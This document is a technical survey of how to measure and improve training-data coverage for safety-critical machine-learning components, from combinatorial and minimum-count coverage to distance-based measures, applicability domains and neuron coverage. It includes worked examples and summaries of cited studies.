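Engineers can test whether the factors on their list matter. In the slide presentation, Lanus and colleagues describe leaving particular values of a factor out of the training data and measuring how this affects performance on images with those values. In a collection of satellite images of aircraft, the type of landscape, the hour of day and the image resolution had statistically significant effects on performance, but the camera's viewing angle did not. Engineers can use such an experiment to justify dropping a factor, but not to discover one that nobody recorded.

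### Minimum counts and the largest gaps

All these measures count a pair as covered if at least one image contains it. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, instead require a minimum number of records. They call a combination a pattern and write X for any factor whose value is left open. With binary factors for night, rain and child, in that order, 1XX matches any image taken at night and X11 matches any image of a child in the rain. A pattern is covered if at least $\tau$ records match it. They suggest setting $\tau$ to about 30, based on a rule of thumb from statistics.

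Listing every uncovered pattern would be repetitive, because a dataset without night images also lacks children at night, rain at night and so on. Asudeh and colleagues therefore report only maximal uncovered patterns. Such a pattern matches too few records, but letting any one of its fixed values vary gives a pattern that matches enough. One of their examples has the five records 010, 001, 000, 011 and 001. If these described driving images and a first digit of 0 meant daytime, all five would show daytime scenes.

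| Minimum, $\tau$ | Uncovered patterns (of 27) | Maximal uncovered patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1XX (night) |
| 2 | 15 | 1XX (night), X00 (adult, dry), X10 (adult, rain), X11 (child, rain) |

Maximal uncovered patterns give a reviewer a short list of the broadest gaps, which is more useful than a percentage. Asudeh and colleagues examined a dataset of 6,889 criminal defendants and counted a pattern as uncovered if it had fewer than ten records. They found 65 maximal uncovered patterns across sex, age, race and marital status. One was widowed Hispanic people, of whom the dataset had only two. Both had offended several times, so a model could learn to predict reoffending for all widowed Hispanic people.

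The list of maximal uncovered patterns can be long. Suppose there are 20 records and 20 binary factors, and each record has a 1 for a different factor and 0 for the rest. Set the minimum at 11 records. Fixing any ten factors at 0 rules out ten records and leaves ten, one too few, while releasing any of those factors brings the count up to 11. Each set of ten factors fixed at 0 is therefore a maximal uncovered pattern. There are 184,756 of these, plus 20 more that each fix a single factor at 1. The number grows exponentially with the number of factors, though more slowly than the paper's printed bound of $2^n$. No program can guarantee to list all such patterns in a reasonable time, because writing the list could take too long.

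Engineers can avoid this by covering only patterns that fix up to a chosen number of values, which in practice means requiring t-way coverage with a minimum count. A sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings described by 13 attributes had several thousand maximal uncovered patterns, but fewer than 40 fixed only two values and one fixed a single value.

### Choosing records to fill the gaps

One new record can fill several gaps, so developers can save money by choosing records carefully. The record 001, for example, fills the gaps XX1 and 0XX. Finding the smallest set of records that fills all the required gaps is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Asudeh and colleagues therefore use a greedy method. An expert first writes rules to exclude impossible records, such as pregnant men, and decides which gaps matter. The method then picks the record that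 fills the most remaining gaps, removes those gaps from the list and repeats. The result may not be the smallest possible set, but there is a proven limit on how much larger it can be.

Asudeh and colleagues tested whether filling a gap improves a model by training decision trees to predict reoffending. The dataset included 100 Hispanic women. They kept 20 for testing and trained on 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the others, together with everyone outside the group. With no Hispanic women in the training data, accuracy for the group was below 50%. It rose as they added more, but more slowly after about 40. Overall accuracy stayed at 76%, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the problem.

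The direction of this result is plausible, but the numbers are very uncertain. With 20 test records, each person changes the accuracy by five percentage points, and a measured accuracy of 50% is compatible with a true value from about 30% to 70%. The researchers also removed women and men in the category "other races" from the training data, one group at a time. Accuracy was 39% for the women and 59% for the men. Neither group had any training records, so how badly a model does in a gap depends on how similar the missing group is to the people in the data, as well as on the size of the gap.

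Collecting only the missing combinations can also fail. Cody and colleagues trained their upright-digit network further on digits rotated by 60, 75 or 90 degrees. Using only uncovered images did not improve accuracy at the new angle. Mixing 50 or 100 uncovered images into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. The researchers suggest that uncovered images are unusual cases, and that fitting scattered examples of them distorts what the network has learned about ordinary ones. Results improved when they instead added images from any autoencoder region that contained an uncovered image, which gave the network ordinary examples near each gap as well as the unusual ones.

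*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (Katragadda, Cody and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of choosing which records to label next. The researchers scored each unlabelled record by the combinations it would add, up to 6-way, giving smaller combinations more weight. With the model used during selection, choosing the highest-scoring records did worse than choosing at random on four of six datasets, though by no more than 2%. Choosing by the score multiplied by the model's uncertainty about the record did better than random choice on five of the six. The slides by Lanus and colleagues mention a study in which retraining on a few images chosen by set-difference coverage did better than retraining on the same number chosen at random.

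On the safest reading of these mixed results, developers should use a list of gaps to decide where to collect data, but not which records to keep. If the data contains no rainy nights, for example, they should collect a varied sample of them, continue to train on ordinary conditions, and then retest the model on both.

### How often combinations occur

Requiring a minimum number of records for each combination does not ensure that the combinations are balanced. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 records and two factors with four values each, which gives 16 pairs of values. Pair coverage is 100% whether the dataset has about 62 records for each pair or 985 for one pair and one for each of the other 15.

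This difference matters little for ordinary software, where one test with the right combination is often enough to trigger a fault. It matters more for a learned component, because repetition affects what the component learns. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), a team from Virginia Tech and NIST, therefore measured how often each combination occurs in training data. They also studied the effect of skew, meaning an imbalance between those frequencies, on several classical machine-learning algorithms. Their pilot study used a single dataset and made three observations:

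- Skew can raise performance as well as lower it.
- Standard measures of how important a feature is to a model do not predict the effect of skew.
- Adding more data may not remove the effect.

The last observation makes sense if new data repeat the old imbalance. The slides by Lanus and colleagues describe a classifier that was meant to distinguish huskies from wolves but learned to detect snow, because its training data lacked huskies in snow. More photographs of wolves in snow would strengthen the mistake. Skew could help, however, if the extra examples show a difficult combination. Requiring equal frequencies may therefore be no safer than deliberately including more of the hard cases, and developers have to retrain and test the model to find out which works better.

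*Explainable Validation and Feature Reduction in Machine Learning* (Badorf, Durso and colleagues, 2026), a later work with NIST, compares how often combinations occur in different classes. Combinations that are much more common in one class than another are called distinguishing combinations, and snow in the wolf photographs is a likely example. The researchers used them to decide which features a model could do without, and the results were about as good as those of principal component analysis, a standard method whose output is harder to interpret. Reviewers could use a list of distinguishing combinations to look for shortcuts in a dataset, but not to determine how much skew a model can tolerate.

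### Which premises survive

Combination coverage clearly supports only one premise of the safety argument, that the data contain enough correct examples of every region. Engineers can verify this for all pairs or triples with reasonable effort by setting minimum counts and checking the labels. But the regions are now much larger, which makes it harder to believe that a component treats all inputs in a region alike. In the domain with ten factors of four values, a single pair spans $4^8 = 65{,}536$ cells.

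The evidence does not support the premise that the factors capture everything, because the digit study found a link between coverage and errors only after the researchers added the right factor. The same study counts against the premise that a component behaves acceptably wherever it has enough examples, at least if "enough" means that every pair of factor values occurs in training. At 90 degrees, the network misclassified 79% of the 6,848 images that met that condition.

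The argument also needs a new premise, that no dangerous failure depends on a combination of more than t factors. The rare danger, one of the four test cases for coverage measures, shows why. If "child" and "running" are both on the list of factors, a dataset without a running child is missing a pair. But suppose the detector fails only on a child who runs out from behind a parked car at dusk. That is a 4-way combination, and a dataset can contain every pair and triple within it without containing any such scene.

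Results on the other cases depend on how engineers apply the measure. Near-duplicates do not affect plain t-way coverage, but adding nine copies of every image would raise a pattern with three records to the recommended minimum of 30, so developers should count independent scenes. Fog goes unnoticed if nobody listed it as a factor. Wrong labels can show up as a gap if the label is a factor and clothing is recorded separately. For example, if every man in dark clothes is labelled "empty road", the data will not contain the pair of dark clothes and "pedestrian".

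## Coverage by distance to the nearest example

Coverage measured by counting cells or combinations depends on where engineers place the bin edges. With VerticalCAS's 30-foot altitude bins, intruders 1 foot and 29 feet above the aircraft share a bin, but intruders at 29 and 31 feet do not. Distance measures need no bins, because each example is treated as evidence about the inputs near it.

Factors measured in different units need a common scale, since feet and seconds cannot be added. Engineers usually rescale every factor to run from 0 to 1, and the range they choose for each factor affects every distance. A 30-foot difference becomes 0.01 if altitude runs from −1,500 to 1,500 feet, but only 0.0015 if it runs from −10,000 to 10,000 feet.

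### Four measures

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the examples and $T$ the target region, meaning the conditions that the data should cover.

The *convex hull* is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every example. In two dimensions, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the examples. Hull coverage is the share of $T$ inside the hull. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) uses this ratio for data about how a mechanical system responds to its controls.

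*Ball coverage* is the share of $T$ that lies within a chosen distance $r$ of at least one example.

The *covering radius* is the largest distance from any point of the target region to its nearest example, a definition that *An Optimization Framework for Denoising Generation* (2026) applies to the training sets of generative models:

$$\rho = \sup_{x \in T}\, \min_i \lVert x - x_i \rVert$$

A smaller $\rho$ is better, and developers do not have to choose a radius first.

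A *kernel density estimate* puts a small bell-shaped hill on every example and averages the hills. With $d$ factors and hills of width $h$, the density at $x$ is

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n\,(2\pi h^2)^{d/2}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_i \rVert^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

It is high where examples are plentiful and close to zero where there are none nearby.

### Where the measures disagree

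Suppose that a system has two factors, each running from 0 to 1, and that a team has tested it only at the limits. Its 40 examples lie around the edge of a square, 0.1 apart. The convex hull is the whole square, so hull coverage is 100%. But the centre is 0.5 from the nearest example, which makes the covering radius 0.5. With $h = 0.1$, the density at the centre is about 67,000 times lower than at the middle of an edge. Ball coverage can take almost any value, depending on $r$:

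| Radius $r$ | Share of the square covered | Total area of the 40 discs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 126% |
| 0.2 | 63% | 503% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 3,142% |

The last column counts overlaps repeatedly and includes the parts of discs that stick out of the square. Hirschle, Kirov and colleagues compared such measures in *Coverage-Driven Synthetic Data Generation for Machine Learning Assurance* (2024). According to Stefani and colleagues' summary of the comparison, the hull is insensitive to density inside it, while a measure based on spheres depends heavily on the radius and can score above one. A score above one is a sign of overcounting, since the covered part of a region can't be larger than the region. Calculating the covered part exactly is hard when there are many factors, but *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) describes a way to estimate the volume of overlapping balls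 by sampling random points and correcting for those that lie in several balls.

Hirschle and colleagues proposed kernel density as a more scalable way to find regions with little data, which developers can fill with synthetic data. In the example, the new data would go in the middle of the square. But density is also low for conditions that cannot occur, so engineers still need a target region before they generate data.

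Real data often has holes, which makes the hull a poor description of it. *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (2020) compares the hull with a one-class model, which learns a boundary around the data, in eight case studies. The one-class model captured holes and gaps between clusters that the hull missed. Christensen and colleagues removed a region from VerticalCAS's recorded data and measured what share of points from that region each method still accepted. The hull accepted 54.7%, and their kernel method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% when also given examples of the excluded region.

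For two factors, a Voronoi diagram is more informative than any of these percentages. It divides the plane into cells, one per example, each containing the points closer to that example than to any other. Large cells indicate sparse data, and the point farthest from its nearest example is always at a corner of a cell or on the edge of the target region. Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues use these diagrams to find regions with too few similar examples, which extends their earlier work on minimum counts to continuous factors. For many factors, they use a randomised approximation.

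Some measures adapt the radius to the data, which can hide gaps. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (2026) measures how well synthetic datasets cover the real ones used to test a model. It draws a ball around each synthetic dataset, reaching to its fifth-nearest neighbour. An isolated synthetic dataset therefore gets a very large ball, and a distant test dataset may count as covered only because it falls inside. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) reduces this problem by centring the balls on the real samples, which have fewer outliers, and counting how many balls contain a generated sample.

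On the four test cases for coverage measures, distance-based measures do about as well as cell-based ones. Near-duplicates barely change the hull, ball coverage or covering radius, but they can satisfy a rule that requires a minimum number of neighbours. Distance-based measures miss both fog that isn't a listed factor, because it has no coordinate, and wrong labels, because they don't move any points. The covering radius does best on the rare danger. If the factors describe a child running into the road, a dataset without an example of one has a large gap there, however rarely the scene occurs.

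### What distance can guarantee

Distance can support a mathematical guarantee if neither the component's output nor the correct answer changes too fast. Let $f(x)$ be the output and $g(x)$ the correct answer, and suppose they change by at most $L_f$ and $L_g$ per unit of distance. (Mathematicians call such functions Lipschitz.) If $x_i$ is the example nearest to a new input $x$, then

$$|f(x)-g(x)| \le |f(x_i)-g(x_i)| + (L_f+L_g)\,\lVert x-x_i\rVert$$

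The error at a new input is at most the error at the nearest example, plus the most that the gap between the output and the correct answer can grow between the two inputs. If no example has an error above $e$, the error anywhere in the target region is at most $e + (L_f+L_g)\rho$.

For example, a component might estimate a car's stopping distance from its speed, up to 70 km/h (19.4 m/s). With steady braking at 8 m/s², the true distance at speed $v$ is $v^2/16$ metres, which grows by at most 2.5 metres for each extra metre per second. If the estimate changes by at most 3 metres for each extra metre per second, the error changes by at most 5.5 metres. If the estimate is also within 0.3 metres of the truth at every tested speed, the spacing of the tests limits the error at all other speeds. With tests 1 m/s apart, every speed is within 0.5 m/s of a test, so the error is at most $0.3 + 5.5 \times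 0.5 = 3.05$ metres. With tests 0.2 m/s apart, the limit is 0.85 metres.

This conclusion is stronger than any that counting cells can support, because it holds at every speed, tested or not. It also rests on two numbers that engineers can examine, rather than on the vague premise that inputs in a region are alike.

For neural networks, $L_f$ is hard to determine. Multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch distances gives a simple upper limit, so ten layers that can each double a distance give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. The true value is usually much lower, since no input is likely to undergo the maximum stretch in every layer. But if 1,024 were the best limit available for the stopping-distance component, tests 1 m/s apart would guarantee only an error below 514 metres. Measuring the network's slope between test points does not give an upper limit, because the slope might be steeper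 elsewhere.

Distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how similar two images are. If every colour value in one of SMIRK's camera images rises by one step out of 255, the new image is about 1,041 units from the old one, but nobody could see the difference. Erasing a distant pedestrian who is 20 pixels wide, 45 pixels tall and 20 steps darker than the road moves the image by about 1,039 units. Any radius large enough to include the brighter image would therefore also include the image without the pedestrian. For this reason, developers often measure distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a trained network represents its inputs.

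The guarantee also fails where the correct answer changes abruptly. There are no values between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", so no finite $L_g$ exists at the boundary. A weaker guarantee is possible away from the boundary. Suppose SMIRK's detector gives a training image a confidence of 0.9, and the confidence changes by at most 2 per unit of distance on some suitable scale. The confidence then stays above the threshold of 0.448 for every image within $(0.9-0.448)/2 = 0.226$ units. The detector is correct on all of these images only if they all show a pedestrian, which engineers have to establish separately. More data can narrow the uncertain strip around a boundary but cannot remove it.

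### The cost of more dimensions

Halving the distance to the nearest example takes about twice as many examples with one factor, four times as many with two, and $2^d$ times as many with $d$. Cells of side 0.1 number $10^d$, and even an example at the centre of every cell leaves the corners $0.05\sqrt{d}$ away:

| Factors, $d$ | Cells of side 0.1 | Covering radius with every cell filled |
|---|---|---|
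| 1 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 1 million | 0.12 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.16 |
| 100 | $10^{100}$ | 0.50 |

Randomly sampled data leave gaps that a regular grid avoids. *Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) derives an upper bound on the probability that some ball of a given size contains no sample. For data drawn uniformly at random from a unit square, the bound implies that about 6,200 examples are enough to put every point within 0.1 of an example, with 99% probability. A regular grid does this with 64. With six factors instead of two, the numbers are about 23 billion for random data and 4.8 million for a grid.

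Real inputs are rarely spread out like this, because their values depend on each other. *Using Machine Learning for Model Physics* (Krasnopolsky, 2020) describes a network that replaces the calculation of solar heating in a weather agency's climate model. It has 562 inputs, so a training set with just two values per input would need $2^{562}$ examples. The developers could use 200,000 because they took them from runs of the climate model, which produces only physically plausible atmospheres. The network was accurate and about 60 times faster than the original code. Krasnopolsky adds that the shape of the region of plausible inputs is often very hard to determine, and that a network can become unreliable when the simulated climate drifts to the edge of its training data.

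Formulas that assume an even spread can also give absurd results in high dimension. DataEval offers a radius at which a ball would hold $2k$ of $n$ evenly spread samples, and counts a sample as uncovered if fewer than $k$ others lie within that radius. To find $r$, one sets the volume of a $d$-dimensional ball (on the left) equal to the share of a unit cube that $2k$ samples would occupy:

$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{\Gamma(1+d/2)}\; r^d = \frac{2k}{n}$$

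With a million samples, 100 dimensions and $k = 20$, $r$ is 2.25. Two random points in a 100-dimensional unit cube are about 4.1 apart, and most of a ball of radius 2.25 lies outside the cube, so nearly every sample would count as uncovered even if the samples were spread uniformly. For uneven data, DataEval's guide recommends its adaptive method, which flags a fixed percentage of the most isolated samples. It can therefore rank gaps but cannot show that a dataset has none.

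### Why new points fall outside the hull

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as a new sample falling inside the convex hull of the training data, and argues from theory and experiments that this almost never happens above about 100 dimensions. Many engineers assume that a network is safe while it interpolates and risky once it extrapolates. Under this definition, that assumption would make almost every high-dimensional input risky.

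For example, suppose that each of 100 coordinates follows a standard bell curve. A new point then lies about $\sqrt{100} = 10$ units from the centre. If it is inside the hull, at least one training example must lie at least as far out in the same direction. But in any single direction the examples also follow a standard bell curve, so the chance that a given example exceeds 10 is about $8 \times 10^{-24}$. With a million examples, the chance that at least one exceeds 10 is less than one in $10^{17}$. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes the general point that volume in high dimension concentrates near the boundary, so new points tend to lie there too.

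*Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the hull test becomes useless once dimensions outnumber examples, because the hull is then a flat slice of the space and new points almost always fall outside it. Camera images are an extreme case. SMIRK's images have over a million values each, but its training set has only about 111,000 images.

Networks classify most such points correctly, so lying outside the hull is not by itself evidence of failure. This does not show that networks can handle inputs far from their data, because a new point outside the hull can still be about as close to the training examples as they are to each other. The result also does not apply to a description with four or five factors, where many new points fall inside the hull.

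Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the conclusion depends on the space used for the measurement. He compressed the activity of networks' last hidden layers and found that it varied in only a few dimensions, fewer in better models. Most test points were inside the hull in that smaller space, but being inside did not seem to be what mattered for performance. Both papers support the conclusion that, for a safety argument, hull membership is a poor test of whether a network will work.

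Engineers sometimes avoid high dimension by checking two factors at a time. *Application of convex hull analysis for the evaluation of data heterogeneity* compares hospitals this way. For each pair of measurements, such as blood oxygen and bicarbonate, it calculates the share of one hospital's patients who fall inside the convex hull of another's. This shows where one hospital's patients differ from those used to train a model at the other, but a patient can fall inside the hull for every pair and still have an unusual combination of three measurements.

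### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists have long used distance to decide when to trust a learned model. A model that predicts toxicity from a molecule's structure has an applicability domain, the set of molecules similar enough to its training data for its predictions to be usable. The software library *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026) includes 11 ways to define this domain, including simple ranges, convex hulls and the distance to the nearest training molecules.

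A common measure is Tanimoto similarity, the number of structural features that two molecules share divided by the number that occur in either. If they share 30 features out of 50, the similarity is 0.6. *ToxLens* (2026) divides test molecules into four groups by their similarity to the closest training molecule. The chance that the model ranked a random toxic molecule above a random harmless one was 0.86 in the most similar group and 0.77 in the least similar. Guessing would score 0.5. The pattern varied widely between kinds of toxicity. For one hormone receptor the score rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but on the Ames test, which detects damage to genes, it changed little. Distance is therefore informative about groups of molecules, but *ToxLens* warns against using it as a rule for individual ones.

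Distance also affects how much developers can trust a model's confidence. In *ToxLens*, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.08 for the molecules most similar to the training data and 0.13 for the least similar. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026), which measures distance with kernel density, reports that predictions for materials and their error bars also became less reliable farther from the training data.

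The boundary of the domain depends on the similarity threshold. *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025) examines 18,992 computer-generated molecules that a model had rated over 99% likely to have an odour. The share inside the domain was 93.0% at a threshold of 0.2465, 68.5% at 0.35 and 55.7% at 0.40. A statement that most inputs lie inside the domain therefore means little without the threshold and the error rate at that threshold.

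### The area of applicability in mapping

Environmental scientists have a method that links the two. They train models on field measurements, then use them to map properties such as vegetation in places that nobody has visited. Meyer and Pebesma, in *Predicting into unknown space?* (2020), proposed a dissimilarity index for each location $k$ on the map:

$$DI_k = \frac{d_k}{\bar d}$$

Here $d_k$ is the distance from the location to the nearest training point, and $\bar d$ is the average distance between training points. Both are distances between values of the predictors, such as rainfall and temperature, not distances on the ground. A mountain in another country can therefore be closer to the training data than a nearby valley.

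The area of applicability consists of the locations whose index is below a threshold. According to *waywiser* (2023), a software package that implements the method, the threshold is the 75th percentile of the index among the training data plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.1 and 0.2, the threshold is $0.2 + 1.5 \times 0.1 = 0.35$.

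Inside this area, scientists assume that the model's cross-validation error holds. They measure this error by repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. Meyer and Pebesma compared the index with the true error across a map and, according to *waywiser*, found that a higher index often correlated with a larger error.

They also showed that the method of testing changes the area where the measured error applies. In one example, 500 training points clustered around 50 locations. If scientists split the points at random, most test points have a neighbour from the same cluster in the training set. The measured error is then low, but it applies only to places that closely resemble a cluster. If scientists hold out whole clusters instead, the error is usually higher but applies to a larger area. Neighbouring video frames in driving data have the same effect as clustered points.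 This is a reason to publish a distance threshold only together with the test that produced it.

One isolated training point can bring a location into the area of applicability, even though a model learns little from a single example. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) therefore adds a local density, the number of training points within the threshold distance of the location.

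### Checking distance at run time

The same calculation can protect a system in use. A monitor measures each new input's distance to the training data, and the system rejects the prediction or hands over control if the distance is too large. Christensen and colleagues suggest several warning levels, so that a system can respond before it reaches the edge of its domain.

The monitor also rejects some inputs the system was meant to handle. Christensen and colleagues set their threshold to exclude about 10% of valid inputs like those in the recorded data. They tested the monitor on a mixture of points from across the intended domain, points just outside it and points near the recordings. Over 99% of the points it accepted were inside the domain. But it accepted only 59% of the points inside the domain for VerticalCAS, and 46% for the horizontal version, because the recordings did not cover large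 parts of the domain. Such a monitor makes poor coverage safer by interrupting the system when it might make an error. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens next, since an interrupted collision-avoidance system may leave the pilot without advice.

### Choosing examples by distance

Developers can also use distance to decide which data to label or keep. Core-set selection picks a small subset so that no example is far from a chosen one. The usual method starts with any example and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen, which gives a covering radius at most twice the smallest possible for a subset of that size.

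When few examples can be labelled, minimising the covering radius tends to waste labels on outliers. Suppose that 49 examples lie near 0 on a line, 50 lie near 10 and one lies at 30, and that developers can label two. To minimise the covering radius, they must label the outlier, which leaves one of the two large groups without a label. *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (2022) introduced ProbCover, which instead fixes a radius and chooses examples so that as much of the data as possible lies within that radius of at least one of them. With a radius of 1, it labels one example in each large group and covers 99% of the data.

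ProbCover comes with an upper limit on the error of a classifier that copies the label of the nearest example. Such a classifier can be wrong only for inputs outside every ball or in balls that contain more than one class. A larger radius reduces the first group but enlarges the second, and *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* leaves the choice of radius as an open problem. In experiments, ProbCover did significantly better than other methods when labels were scarce. Bae, Noh and Sutherland (2024), in *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning*, replaced the hard edge of the ball with a gradual one. The resulting method, MaxHerding, was much less sensitive to settings like the radius and beat earlier methods on several image benchmarks when few labels were available.

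Selection can also help when data are plentiful but repetitive. *Less is More* (2025) used a coverage method to choose a subset of text that a language model had generated. A classifier trained on the subset was more accurate than one trained on all the text.

These studies measure average accuracy, which favours methods that ignore outliers. In a safety-critical dataset, the point at 30 might be the only image of a child running into the road. Developers who use ProbCover or MaxHerding to save on labelling should first list the dangerous cases and label them, however few neighbours they have.

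## Coverage measured inside a trained network

Distances between pixel values are a poor measure of how much images differ in what they show, and hand-written factors leave out many of those differences. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that a camera could take at least $10^{400}$ different pictures of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels. If ten yes-or-no factors split these evenly into 1,024 cells, each cell would still hold about $10^{397}$ pictures. The paper concludes that a team's dataset will still differ greatly from a random sample, however many factors the team controls.

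Engineers can instead describe each image by its embedding, the list of numbers that a later layer of a trained network produces for it. Images with similar content tend to have similar embeddings, even when their pixels differ. VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, can reduce an image to an embedding of 512 numbers.

*Feature-space coverage* is the share of the embedding space that a training or test dataset reaches. *Neuron coverage* is the share of a network's neurons that a set of inputs activates. It describes how thoroughly the inputs exercise that one network.

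### Covering a learned feature space

Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, proposed manifold combination coverage. The name comes from the idea that real images lie close to a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. They used a variational autoencoder, which is an autoencoder whose training also pushes each number in the compressed list to follow a standard bell curve. The method has three steps:

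1. Train the autoencoder, then use its first half, the encoder, to turn each image into $\kappa$ numbers.
2. Divide the range of each number into $k$ sections that are equally likely under the bell curve. For three sections, the boundaries are at about −0.43 and 0.43.
3. Count the combinations of sections that contain at least one image, and divide by $k^\kappa$.

This is cell coverage with learned factors in place of named ones. Byun and Rayadurgam used eight numbers with three sections each, which gives $3^8 = 6{,}561$ combinations. They trained the encoder on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and measured the coverage of digits from EMNIST, a larger collection with 28,000 images of each digit. (EMNIST also contains letters, but they reported only digits.)

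| Images | Manifold combination coverage | Neuron coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 14.1% | 73.3% |
| Only 4s | 29.9% | 73.4% |
| All ten digits | 83.6% | 73.5% |
| MNIST training set | 88.8% | 73.5% |

A test set containing only 4s has almost the same neuron coverage as one with all ten digits, so neuron coverage does not reveal that nine digits are missing. Manifold combination coverage drops sharply when they are. Byun and Rayadurgam also used Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 to 1, to measure how strongly the digit in an image was associated with the targets the image reached. It was 0.83 for manifold combinations and 0.13 for neurons.

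The experiment did not test whether low coverage predicts errors. The scores for the ten separate digits add up to 214.6%, but together the digits fill only 83.6% of the combinations, so each filled combination contains 2.6 different digits on average. A combination that has a 4 but no 9 still counts as filled, although a classifier may need examples of both.

The other weakness is that the score treats all empty combinations alike. About 735 combinations contain none of MNIST's 60,000 training images. If the images followed the bell curves exactly, each combination would hold about nine, and probably no more than one or two would be empty. Some of the empty combinations may be real gaps, while others may correspond to no possible digit. Engineers can rule out a named cell such as "snow at 35 °C", but they cannot tell from the description "third number high, sixth number low" whether such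 a digit is possible. They can, however, run the second half of the autoencoder on a point in an empty combination and look at the image it produces.

Generated images need this kind of inspection. Byun and Rayadurgam used a similar autoencoder to generate about 300,000 images of digits, and a classifier got 1,000 of them wrong. They checked those 1,000 by hand and found that only 663 were valid tests. The rest had the wrong label or were too confusing even for people.

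Byun and Rayadurgam call their choice of eight numbers and three sections arbitrary. Their image generator used 32 numbers, and dividing each into three sections would give about 1.9 quadrillion combinations. Input distribution coverage, which Dola and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by counting only t-way combinations of sections. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) explains that the method first filters out inputs unlike the encoder's training data, because the encoder's numbers are reliable only for familiar kinds of input.

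### Covering the neurons

Let $N$ be the set of neurons in a network and $o_n(x)$ the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$. With a threshold $t$, the neuron coverage of a test set $T$ is

$$NC(T) = \frac{\big|\{\,n \in N : \max_{x \in T} o_n(x) > t\,\}\big|}{|N|}$$

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage with DeepXplore. It can be very easy to satisfy. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (Mani, Tamilselvam and colleagues, 2019) reports that another team reached 100% coverage with 25 slightly altered images of digits.

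Two refinements use the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data. *k-multisection neuron coverage* divides each range into $k$ sections and is the share of all sections that the tests reach. *Neuron boundary coverage* gives each neuron two targets, one below its range and one above it. Suppose that a neuron's outputs ran from 0 to 10 in training, and that four test images produce 0.4, 3.1, 3.6 and 11.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the neuron counts as covered. The tests reach two of its sections if $k$ is 5, and one of its two boundary targets.

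The output of 11.2 might come from an unusual but valid scene, or from static. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) warns that invalid inputs can raise coverage, so a test set with a higher score is not necessarily better. In ordinary software, malformed inputs mostly run the code that checks for them, but a neural network has no separate part for handling such inputs.

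Yuan and colleagues tried to avoid arbitrary thresholds and sections with a layer-wise criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), in 2023. It measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. For a layer $l$ with $m_l$ neurons, it averages the absolute covariances between all pairs of neurons, then adds up the layers:

$$NLC = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i,j} \big|\mathrm{cov}(o_i, o_j)\big|$$

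Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that adding tests can lower this score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by updating the score only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the lowest score was between 0.8% and 10.4% below the highest, depending on the network and dataset. They also found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total. The score has no maximum, so developers cannot tell when they have tested enough.

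### Whether the scores track faults

Researchers have questioned neuron coverage since at least 2019, when Li and colleagues argued that its apparent success at finding faults came from the search for adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors) and not from the coverage itself. According to Kim and colleagues, a 2020 study by Harel-Canada and colleagues found that raising neuron coverage can produce less natural images and can even go together with finding fewer faults.

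Larger test sets tend to have higher coverage and to reveal more faults, so in a study that varies their size, almost any coverage measure can correlate with the faults found. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues drew test subsets of many sizes for eight pairings of a network with an image collection. To estimate the number of faults, they grouped similar misclassified images and counted each group as one fault. The rank correlation between input distribution coverage and the share of faults found was at least 0.99 in every pairing. Distance-based surprise coverage correlated equally strongly. It measures how far each test image's neuron outputs are from those of the nearest training image, divides the range of distances into buckets and counts the buckets that contain at least one test image.

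*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) instead compared test sets of equal size. For each of six pairings of network and dataset, the researchers drew 60 random sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. That made 30 settings, and they counted the ones in which a higher score went with more faults to a statistically significant degree:

| Measure | Significant positive correlations, out of 30 |
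|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 |
| k-multisection neuron coverage | 5 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0 |
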